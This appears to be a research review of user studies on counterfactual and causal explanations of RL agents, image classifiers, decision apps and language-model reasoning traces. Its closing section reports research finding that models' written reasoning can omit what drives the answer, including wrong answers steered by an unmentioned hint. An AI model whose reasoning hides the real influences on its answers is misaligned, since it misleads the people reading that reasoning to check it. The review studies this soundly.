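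People who saw the replacements rated the explanations as more useful (p = 0.035), detailed (p = 0.009) and actionable (p = 0.047), and reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.034). The difference in satisfaction was not quite significant (p = 0.0502), and there was no significant difference in completeness, reliability or trustworthiness. The tests were one-sided, and none of the differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the eight ratings. Gajcin and Dusparic still worried that confidence may have risen without any gain in accuracy, and noted a similar result for systems that make single predictions.

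### Runs from unfamiliar places

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested whether lay users could learn how an agent behaves outside the conditions it was trained in. Their agents moved through four connected rooms toward a goal. Some participants watched runs in which a separate program steered the agent to a random reachable place, then handed control back to the policy. Others watched ordinary runs from the training room, chosen either at random or because they contained the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. Everyone watched ten videos and answered ten questions.

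| Videos shown | Recognized the agent's run among three (chance 33%) | Predicted success or failure (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary runs | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Runs with the most certain moments | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Runs from unfamiliar places | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

The runs from unfamiliar places significantly improved recognition, but only to about chance. The other two groups did far worse than chance because the videos had misled them. The agent usually succeeded in the room they had watched and usually failed in the test room, and one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. Runs from other rooms seem to have weakened this assumption without teaching people to recognize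 how the agent fails.

The differences on the prediction task were not significant, but a gap of five or six points would be hard to detect with about 20 people per group. The scores are also less impressive than they look next to the 50 percent chance level. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75 percent of the time, more often than any group.

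### Runs chosen to surprise the viewer

A program can also choose the runs that differ most from what the viewer probably expects. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a delivery robot that loses one point for every step and three for driving through mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. They may also expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The most useful run to show next is one where the detour would take four extra steps and the robot drives through the mud. The viewer then knows that the penalty for mud is between the penalties for two and four steps.

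An earlier method judged how informative a run was by comparing it with runs in which the robot takes one different action and then behaves optimally. Lee and colleagues argue that people rarely imagine such alternatives, and that some make no sense under any consistent set of preferences. For example, the robot might avoid one patch of mud and then drive through another. Their program instead samples preferences that the viewer might still think the robot has, works out what the robot would do under each, and picks the real run that rules out the most beliefs. Participants saw only the robot's real runs, so they had to imagine the alternatives themselves.

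The study recruited 216 people and analyzed data from 212. Participants watched five to seven runs in each of three simple worlds, then predicted the robot's best path in 18 new scenes. The paper gives no chance level, but random paths would rarely be optimal. On easy tests, people who had seen the surprising runs were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those who had seen runs chosen by the older method (p = 0.002). On hard tests, the surprising-runs group did better, at 44 percent compared with 37 percent (p = 0.048). The overall difference was not significant, and the surprising runs took more mental effort.

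Within each method, half the participants saw runs that introduced the robot's preferences a few features at a time. The four groups' averages show where the loss on easy tests came from.

| How the program chose runs | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% |
| Surprising, all features from the start | 75% | 42% |
| Older method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% |
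| Older method, all features from the start | 91% | 39% |

The whole loss on easy tests came from the group that saw surprising runs with all the features from the start. This suggests that surprise is a problem mainly when people have to revise several beliefs at once. But in two of the three worlds, the program also chose somewhat less informative runs for this group to keep the number of runs equal, which may also have contributed to the loss.

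Lee and colleagues told participants which features could matter and asked them to work out how much each one mattered. The study therefore doesn't show whether alternative runs help people find a feature they did not expect.

### When a sentence names the cause

A program can also compare the runs itself and tell the viewer what it found. In *Experiential Explanations*, the user asks why the agent did not take some other action. The program makes the agent take that action, lets the policy finish the run, and compares the result with the agent's own run. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, do this by training an extra network for each source of reward or penalty c, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Its estimate of how strongly c influences action a in situation s follows the rule

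U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward from c on reaching the next situation s′, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The absolute value makes a large penalty count as a strong influence. The program averages these influences along both runs and puts the main difference into a sentence, such as that going down leads past dangerous blue obstacles and going up "feels safer".

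The team's first human study had 81 participants, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down. The experimenters chose the dangerous object only after the first prediction, so that everyone began with a wrong answer. Of the 21 people who then read such sentences, 18 (86 percent) got both remaining predictions right. So did 14 of the 21 who saw the agent's average expected rewards, 12 of the 19 who saw a heat map of them, and 11 of the 20 who got no explanation and saw only the correct answer after each prediction. Random guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant.

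The second study had 96 participants and used a game similar to Minecraft. The experimenters changed the pictures, for instance by making zombies look like ducks, so that familiarity with Minecraft would not help. Before any explanation, participants guessed which of two options the agent would choose. They later answered a question about what it would do next or avoid. In the group that read the sentences, 41 percent were right on the first question, where chance was 50 percent, and 72 percent were right on the second. Of those who saw numerical values instead, 28 percent were right both times. Among those given no explanation, the share fell from 38 to 34 percent.

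These gains are large, but much of the improvement came from the sentences, which named the dangerous object in the first study and listed the agent's next priorities in the second. Participants could read what they would otherwise have had to infer. The sentences can also be wrong about the agent. In the first environment, the extra networks together predicted the agent's action only 72 percent of the time, though agreement rose above 90 percent where the influences were strongest.

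With a rule-based agent, a program can take the reasons for an action directly from the rules. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents that store their beliefs, goals and preferences explicitly. In one example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee. A full explanation contains six reasons, including that Ann's office, which also has coffee, is empty. If someone asks why the agent used its own card instead of a colleague's, two reasons are enough: it has its own card and prefers to use it. This is a contrastive explanation, which explains an action by comparing it with a particular alternative.

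Winikoff analyzed responses from 104 people who saw full, contrastive or no explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust was higher with contrastive than with full explanations (3.5 vs. 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 vs. 3.17 for the drone). Self-rated understanding was significantly higher in only one of six scenarios. The study had no scored test of understanding, so it can't show whether the extra trust came with more knowledge. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

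A contrastive explanation can also compare the agent's action with an alternative the user wasn't wondering about. The robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. That explanation wouldn't have helped someone who wondered why the robot hadn't waited. Winikoff suggests letting users name the alternative themselves, as *Experiential Explanations* does.

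An earlier driving study by Omeiza and colleagues did measure understanding. Winikoff reports that people who received contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This fits the difference between changing a scene and changing an action. To decide who was at fault, people need to know what someone could have done instead. A contrast between actions shows them this, and they can know it without knowing what the car was responding to.

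### Why were the gains smaller?

Differences in the comparison groups explain much of the pattern in these results. *Experiential Explanations* produced large gains over numbers alone or no explanation. In the ACTER study, the comparison group also learned which action to change, and Lee and colleagues compared their runs with others that in theory conveyed the same information by the end. Neither study had a group without explanations, so both methods may help more than these results suggest. The Space Invaders and Pac-Man studies compared edited scenes with weaker alternatives, either unrelated game frames or no edits at all.

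Small samples are a weaker explanation. They could hide a modest benefit in the ACTER study and in Frost and colleagues' prediction task, but Lee and colleagues found no overall difference with 212 participants.

Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the highway task was too complex because people had to connect a chain of several states and actions to one outcome. No experiment described here varied only the length of the chain. In *Experiential Explanations*, people did well with comparisons of whole runs, but the program had already traced the consequences for them. Long chains may therefore be a problem mainly when people have to follow them unaided.

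The number of differences may also matter, as the results for gradually introduced features suggest. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem when they gave people two kinds of explanation together. These people had to put in much more mental effort, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. But keeping edits small is not enough, since ACTER's sequences changed only one or two actions and still didn't help.

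Experiments without people can't settle which of these limits matters more. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) trained a neural network, standing in for a human, on 800 pairs of runs and their rewards. Its predictions of the reward for new runs had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true values, so they accounted for at most 36 percent of the variation. The pairs therefore contain usable information about what the agent's training rewards. But the network received 46 predefined features, such as the average distance to an object, whereas a person has to notice the features first, usually from about ten examples.

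Favoring shorter runs did not make the pairs more informative for the network. Wehner and colleagues warn that this may not hold for people, who can reason about only a few features at once.

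## What do larger experiments with classifiers and decision systems show?

Several experiments with agents left it unclear whether people learned from the edited scenes or just had more to look at. Researchers can control for this better with systems that make one decision at a time, such as a program that labels pictures or an app that says whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. As with an agent, people have to work out whether the output would change if one feature changed. Most of these experiments also use larger samples, and researchers can determine more reliably which features matter by changing a feature in many inputs and counting how often the output changes.

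These systems don't act in sequence, however. Unlike a robot's turn, a classifier's label doesn't affect what the system sees next, so the experiments can't show whether people can trace a cause through a whole run. The task is probably easier than it would be with an agent, so good results may not carry over to agents, but poor results suggest that people would struggle with agents too.

### Planted biases in invented animals

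For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues invented two animals so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted toward the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has the same pair shifted outward. In a narrow range of leg positions between the two, a picture is equally likely to show either animal.

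The team planted two biases in an image classifier's training pictures. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the classifier could use color when the legs were uninformative. The blocks tended to be cubes in clear Peekies and rounded in clear Stretchies, but their shape did not distinguish the animals in the ambiguous range. Only the legs define the animals, so a classifier that uses color or block shape relies on a spurious feature. Background color and the animal's posture varied at random.

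A network might not learn a bias in its training data, so Sixt and colleagues checked what theirs had learned. They compared the classifier's outputs for pairs of pictures that differed in one feature and counted how often the label flipped. They also calculated R², which is high if changing the feature moves the classifier's score in a consistent direction and near zero if it doesn't.

| Feature changed | Labels that flipped | R² | Correct answer in the study |
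|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant |
| Color of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant |
| Color of the background | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant |

The last two rows show that calling posture and background "irrelevant" is a simplification. Bending the animal flipped almost as many labels as changing the shape of its blocks, and the background affected the label in roughly one picture in 40. But these flips had no consistent direction, so someone who called the background relevant was wrong about the classifier's general tendencies, though right about those pictures.

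The main study had 240 lay participants, all with academic degrees. After watching tutorial videos and passing comprehension tests, they saw 50 pictures and judged whether each of the five features was relevant. Guessing would be right half the time. One group saw a grid of ordinary pictures, sorted into five columns by how certain the classifier was. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which each row showed one animal gradually turning into the other. The third group saw "concepts", patterns that a program finds in the network's internal activity and illustrates with highlighted regions of pictures.

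The counterfactuals were valid by construction. The network turns a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) through reversible steps, then calculates its score as w·z + b, where w and b are fixed after training. Adding αw to z therefore raises the score by α‖w‖², and reversing the steps produces a picture that the classifier gives exactly this higher score.

The team excluded 48 people whose written reasons showed that they had copied answers or seriously misunderstood the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the other 192.

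| | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Color (relevant) | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Shape (relevant) | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, people who saw counterfactuals scored less than four points higher than people who saw the grid, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The difference may come from the exclusions, which removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the grid group. If the excluded people were included with scores of 50 percent, both groups would average about 77 percent.

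The results for individual features differed more. Counterfactuals made people much more likely to recognize that color mattered, but 21 percent also called the background relevant, compared with 4 percent of those who saw the grid. About 30 percent of each group wrongly called posture relevant. The differences for legs, color and background were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the team had not planned these comparisons. On average, people marked 3.2 features as relevant after seeing counterfactuals and 2.7 after seeing the grid, so part of the gain on color may reflect a greater readiness to call features relevant.

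Color was hard to find in the grid because both animals came in both colors. One participant reasoned that if color mattered, each animal would have its own color. Most people who expected every picture to fit a rule like this missed the bias, while thinking in terms of tendencies helped others find it. In an earlier study with the grid alone, only 49 percent of 43 participants recognized that color mattered. The counterfactuals made the tendency easier to see because the color shifted as one animal turned into the other.

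The false alarms came from small, unintended changes. The researchers trained a separate network to measure how much each feature changed across a row, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.66 for the legs, 0.62 for shape, 0.44 for color and only 0.045 for the background. In their written reasons, 21 participants mentioned a change in the background. Twelve of them concluded that it was relevant, and the other nine thought it was too slight to matter. But the size of a change is not a reliable guide to a feature's influence, since shape changed more than color but had less influence on the classifier.

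As with the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, people could do well by noticing what changed and what stayed the same. This works only if the program leaves irrelevant features unchanged. The classifier in this study followed a 2018 design, but newer methods have the same requirement. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept per counterfactual. In its example, an edit changed a face's classification from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making a watermark more opaque, without changing the expression, which suggests that the classifier was relying on the watermark.

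The people who saw concepts did far worse than chance, and 81 percent of them said the background was relevant. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal. A region can't show whether the classifier is using the animal's color or its shape, because both are in the same place. Heat maps of an agent's screen have the same limitation.

Participants also had an easier task than a robot's owner would, because the questions named each feature. An owner would have to think of color before deciding whether it mattered. In the coffee-making experiment, where people had many more causes to choose from, most missed the object that the recipe did not need.

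### Predicting what a covered patch will do

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked 323 crowd workers to predict the effect of a particular edit. The main comparison had five groups of 50. The task concerned individual units of InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. A unit is a small part of the network that responds strongly to some pictures and weakly to others.

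In each trial, participants saw a picture that strongly activated a unit and two copies of it, each with a square covering about a sixth of the picture. One square was placed where it weakened the unit's response the most, and the other where it weakened the response the least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

Four of the groups also saw nine reference pictures that strongly activated the same unit. These were ordinary photographs, synthetic images that a program had optimized to activate the unit, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Researchers had expected synthetic images to be especially informative because they are supposed to isolate what causes the response. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so it is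 hard to tell whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face.

People who saw no references were right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw references were right 66 to 68 percent of the time, with no significant difference between the four kinds. Any kind of reference added only six to eight points. The gain would have looked more than twice as large if it had been measured against the 50 percent chance level instead of the group that saw no references.

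Two of the researchers, who had designed the task and knew it well, also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers. A lack of training in machine learning therefore probably wasn't what held the crowd workers back. Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference, and was close to chance for many units. It tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect.

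Simple strategies worked almost as well as studying the references. Choosing the copy whose square hid less of the main object was right 63 percent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid a more uniform patch, such as blue sky. Three of the researchers had separately identified the main objects, using coin flips for pictures without a clear one. A majority vote among the three would have been right about 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than the average crowd worker with references.

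This makes it hard to know how much anyone understood about a particular unit. Participants may have assumed that networks respond to prominent objects, which is often correct. People might similarly assume that a household robot responds to whatever it is handling. That would help the owner whose robot drops glass mugs, but not the owner whose robot fails because someone has moved a plant.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports similar experiments with several networks, including newer ones. It concludes that units were no easier for people to interpret in models that were larger, were trained on more data, or used a different architecture or training scheme.

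Uninformative visual explanations can also make people's predictions less accurate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 crowd workers studied five examples and then predicted a classifier's output for seven new pictures. One group saw heat maps that marked whatever would catch the eye in a picture, regardless of how the classifier worked. This group predicted the output less accurately than people who saw no heat maps. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, by contrast, even edits that were mostly invalid did not lower people's scores, perhaps because the edits still showed which objects tended to change.

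### Counterfactuals in words

A counterfactual can also be a sentence, such as "If John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit." A sentence avoids the problems of generated pictures because it can change one feature and keep the others the same. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested such sentences with a simulated app, SafeLimit. The app uses a standard formula to estimate blood alcohol from five features: the amount drunk, the duration of drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full.

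The researchers picked cases at random and changed one feature step by step until the verdict reversed. They replaced any case in which it never did, so every counterfactual was valid. The 127 participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's verdict after each answer. Along with the verdict, 41 of them read a counterfactual and 43 read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The other 43 saw only the verdict. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback. Half the cases were over the limit, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

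Across both phases, people who read counterfactuals were right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 61.4 percent for causal explanations and 59.0 percent for verdicts alone. The gain over verdicts alone is significant (p = 0.003) but is only about two more correct answers in 40. The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations is not significant.

In the second phase, people were also more accurate on questions about the two categorical features, gender and stomach-fullness, than on questions about weight or duration. They had improved on the categorical features since the first phase, but not on weight, duration or the amount drunk. This pattern did not depend on which explanation they had read. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of possible values may be the reason, since weight had 36 and duration had 60, whereas the categorical features had two each.

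A single numerical counterfactual also gives little information about where the limit lies for anyone else. If John would have been under the limit after three units, a heavier person who ate dinner might still be under it after five. Describing a range may help. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) explained simulated loan decisions to 252 lay users. Some counterfactuals gave a single value that would have led to approval, such as an income of $1,000, and others gave a range, such as $1,000 to $1,500. People who saw ranges understood the system better. Presenting the information as numbers, sentences or pictures made no significant difference to understanding. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how much either type helped.

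This suggests that a robot's owner would learn more easily from "it would have held on if the mug had been ceramic" than from "it would have held on if the mug had weighed 310 grams instead of 340". When weight caused the drop, the owner needs to know the range of weights the robot can handle.

### When the system and common sense disagree

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, tested whether familiarity with the topic makes a difference. The abstract reports 731 participants in four experiments, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 720. Some participants saw the alcohol app, and others saw a fictional chemical safety app that followed the same rules under unfamiliar names. Everyone studied 16 decisions with either counterfactual or causal explanations, then judged 16 new cases. Chance accuracy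 was 50 percent throughout, but there was no group without explanations.

In the first experiment, 177 people predicted what the app would decide. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, but predicted no better after reading them. They were right 66 percent of the time about alcohol and 56 percent of the time about chemicals.

In the second experiment, 173 people said whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. People who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app slightly more often overall than the causal group. They were about 15 points more likely to agree when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less likely when it was unsafe.

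Celar and Byrne suggest that explanations engage people more when they mention a bad outcome, as a counterfactual does when the actual outcome was good. But people who read counterfactuals were also more willing to go ahead in both situations. Participants had generally been too cautious, so becoming less cautious would have raised their scores even if they had not learned much about the app. The net gain was only about 3.5 points, and it came with more decisions to drive while over the limit.

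The last two experiments are the most relevant to spurious features. The researchers reversed all of the app's decisions and the explanations to match, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. When 184 people predicted the reversed app's decisions, they were right 42 percent of the time about alcohol and 52 percent about chemicals. When another 186 people made their own decisions, these matched the reversed app's 43 percent of the time for alcohol and 53 percent for chemicals.

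The score of 42 percent is below chance because people kept predicting what a sensible app would do. If they had ignored the examples and answered exactly like the participants in the first experiment, they would have been right 34 percent of the time. The 16 examples therefore seem to have moved their predictions only about eight points toward what the app did. They rated the reversed explanations as unhelpful, which suggests they noticed something was wrong, but most of them didn't use this to predict the app's next mistake.

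No real app would be wrong every time, and people might respond differently to one that makes occasional mistakes. Still, the result resembles that of the coffee-making experiment, in which people rarely found the cause when they had no reason from the recipe to suspect it. In both cases, knowing the task made it harder to learn about the system. Tešić and Hahn, discussed later, studied the reverse mistake, in which people take explanations of a system as evidence about the world.

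The chemical app better shows how much people can learn from examples when they know little about the subject. Their scores ranged from 52 to 57 percent across the four experiments. Sixteen explained decisions were apparently too few for most people to learn a five-feature rule, even though each explanation named a feature that mattered.

### Does it help to control the counterfactuals?

People might learn more if they could choose which counterfactuals to see. Earlier studies of interactive explanations had mixed results, and some gave the interactive group more information as well as more control. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The 64 participants were students in technical subjects, almost half of them in computer science. They were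 not typical lay users, since most knew something about AI, though little or nothing about methods for explaining it.

The system predicted an outcome from five features labeled only A to E. The outcome depended on A, B and C, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. Participants had 30 minutes to explore ten cases and could ask for sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked. The settings that determined which features the counterfactuals changed were fixed for one group and varied at random for another. Participants in the third group adjusted the settings with sliders and could exclude features altogether.

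Understanding was about the same in all three groups, at 7.7 points out of ten with fixed settings, 7.7 with random settings and 7.4 with sliders. The test included judging which features affected the outcome, predicting new outcomes and saying which change would reverse an outcome. The groups averaged between 3.5 and 4.0 points on the feature question. If that question was worth one point per feature, as the total implies, guessing would have earned 2.5 of the five points.

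With only 21 or 22 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The 95 percent interval for the effect of sliders compared with fixed settings runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better. But people with sliders reported the most frustration and mental effort. They also explored about twice as much as people with fixed settings, measured by the number of cases they selected and counterfactuals they requested.

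People could have learned a lot by using the sliders to exclude most of the features. Someone who excluded A, B and C would probably have received an error message instead of counterfactuals, because D and E alone can't change the outcome. Excluding four features would have tested the remaining one on its own. These tests require excluding 60 or 80 percent of the features, but participants excluded 33 percent on average. Kölmel and colleagues think people used exclusion mainly to make the task simpler, and recommend that interfaces explain what each adjustment can reveal. The experiment did not test such guidance, and without a group that saw no counterfactuals, it can't show how much people learned from them.

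### What do counterfactuals add to ordinary examples?

People can learn a lot from ordinary examples if they also see the system's outputs. Participants in the invented-animals study answered 81 percent of the questions correctly after seeing only pictures sorted by the classifier's certainty. With valid counterfactuals, scores were about four points higher in that study, which was not a statistically significant difference, and about five points higher in the alcohol study than with verdicts alone.

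Counterfactuals seem most useful for finding features that are hard to notice in ordinary examples. Color affected relatively few of the classifier's decisions, and both animals appeared in both colors, so someone looking through the grid could easily dismiss it. Similarly, a household robot might handle most glass mugs well and drop only those in bright sunlight. Its owner could watch many successful runs without suspecting the light, but two runs that differed only in lighting would reveal its effect immediately.

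But naming the feature may work about as well as giving a counterfactual. In the experiments on alcohol and chemicals, causal explanations named the same features as the counterfactuals and led to similar predictions. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants read why an algorithm had rejected students for an internship, then chose courses for the students to take before reapplying. A list of the features that had mattered most led to about as many successful applications as a counterfactual that prescribed one particular change.

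The list worked better when the courses in the counterfactual were slow to complete because of the timetable, which the algorithm had no data on. People with the list found faster alternatives, whereas those with a counterfactual tended to follow its advice. Students shown two counterfactuals made more successful applications than those with the list, but they still took longer to succeed when the timetable was unfavorable. Participants liked the list least, even though they often did as well or better with it.

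A list of features is only available if someone has found out what the system uses. The developer of an agent could find this out by testing many edited scenes, then tell the owner in sentences like those in *Experiential Explanations*. Showing the owner the scenes makes more sense when the developer can't test every feature, or when the owner needs to check a claim. A simulator that moves or recolors one object at a time would avoid the unintended background changes that misled people in the invented-animals study.

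## Can readers tell what drives a language model's output?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in ordinary sentences with words like "wait" and "therefore". They may well be harder to understand than a robot that gives no explanation, because people read the text as if a person had written it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, argue that readers apply the conventions of human writing to construct a plausible account of which sentence led to which. They may then overlook sentences that had a large effect on what the model wrote next. For example, readers usually expect a writer to say only what is relevant, so they tend to treat a sentence containing a number as a premise and "Hmm, let me think" as filler.

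A language model doesn't have to follow these conventions. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it reads the question and everything written so far. If M is the model and Sₖ is the text after k tokens, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the new token at the end. The text is all that carries over from one step to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, loses all memory every ten seconds, and can add one word each time. This person would write whatever helps them continue, perhaps in a private code, and would leave out sums they can do in their head. An observer could easily misread the board. Training often rewards only the final answer, so nothing forces the sentences before it to mean the same to the model as they do to a reader.

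### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. Their definition resembles that of behavior-relevance, with the text so far as the situation and the next sentence as the action. They delete an earlier sentence sⱼ, keep all the others, and have the model write sentence t again. Sentence t depends on sⱼ if

M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without sⱼ) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

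where q is the question, M now stands for the model's whole next sentence, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The test leaves out the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply write it again.

The model always chose the most probable token, so random variation could not cause a difference in its output. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and dropped the ratings in between. They checked 200 of these judgments by hand and agreed with all of them.

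The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two models released in 2025, which had solved 15 grade-school math problems. Each of the 50 test questions showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to find the only one of the four whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they saw how the target sentence began after that deletion.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 percent. People with a technical background did no better than others, and neither did those who already knew about models that write out their reasoning. Spending longer on a question didn't help either. The study had no comparison group.

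However, people did not choose at random. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them picked the same answer. Levy and colleagues report in their results that this answer was correct 40 percent of the time, or on 10 of the 25 questions. Their abstract gives 42 percent, which is impossible with 25 questions. Random guessing would get 10 or more right about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the shared answers were better than guesses. A majority vote would not have corrected most of these errors.

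Accuracy was 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9 percent on Qwen3's, which is below chance. The difference is highly statistically significant for these questions, but the analysis did not account for how results might vary with other questions. With only about 25 questions per model, a few misleading ones could explain much of the gap.

### What did the deletion change?

One of the paper's examples shows why the task is so difficult. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

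- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". A reader looking for the source of the number would choose B, but deleting B makes no difference, probably because the original problem also gives the length of a sprint (another case of overdetermination). The hint suggests that the deleted sentence had something to do with planning, but C and D are both still possible.

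It is also unclear how much C mattered. The experimenters stopped the model after one new sentence, and it might have stated the length of the sprint in the next. In another question, about a dance class, the model finds a quarter of 16 by dividing by 4. After the deletion, it starts to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead. Most participants chose the right sentence here, but deleting it changed only the method of calculation.

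The test may therefore detect fragile wording instead of dependence on content. Suppose the model gives "Wait" a probability of 51 percent as the next word and "Therefore" 49 percent. It will always write "Wait", but almost any edit could make "Therefore" more likely. Something like this may have happened with a question about the price of 16 glasses. After 17 sentences, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the experimenters deleted the first sentence, "Okay, let's see", it began to state the total cost instead. A reader could hardly have predicted this, and most participants chose a sentence that calculates the discount.

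Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single run is not enough to establish causation. They recommend having the model continue many times from the same point and comparing the range of outcomes. They also found that a model may restore deleted content later, and that sentences inserted by hand had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model could plausibly have written itself. Deleting a sentence can also leave text that the model might never have produced.

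Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning causes its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, then copied growing portions of it into a prompt without the hint. As the portions grew, the model usually became gradually more likely to give the wrong answer, with no jump at any one sentence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) likewise describes models whose written reasoning greatly improves their accuracy even though individual steps are interchangeable. A reader who deleted one step and saw the same answer could wrongly conclude that none of the reasoning matters.

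There is also a good case for the deletion test. It measures the model's behavior directly, and someone who understood how one sentence led to the next should be able to predict at least some of the changes. Sentences that look like filler can also matter in more careful tests. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model continue 100 times from each sentence in 20 pieces of reasoning about hard math problems. They compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence with the answers when it wrote something different instead. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt affected the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. This may be because a model that already has a plan will do the necessary calculation anyway. "Let me break this down step by step" is at least a vague plan, so it may affect the answer too.

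But which sentences matter most depends on the measure. When Bogdan and colleagues instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. They also measured how each sentence affects later ones by blocking the model's attention to it. These results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from repeated runs.

Researchers' readings of a model's reasoning can also differ from measurements. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme for labeling how the steps in a model's reasoning relate, for example as premise and conclusion. Four of the researchers applied it by hand and agreed closely with one another, and a language model then labeled a larger set. On competition math problems, the links measured by blocking attention predicted the labeled links no better than picking the nearest steps. The model may use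 the text differently from how people read it, or the measurements may be too noisy over long distances.

A reader may still learn something from the text about where the reasoning is weak, even without knowing what caused the answer. In the same study, 78 percent of the steps the model later approved were correct, compared with 46 percent of those it rejected.

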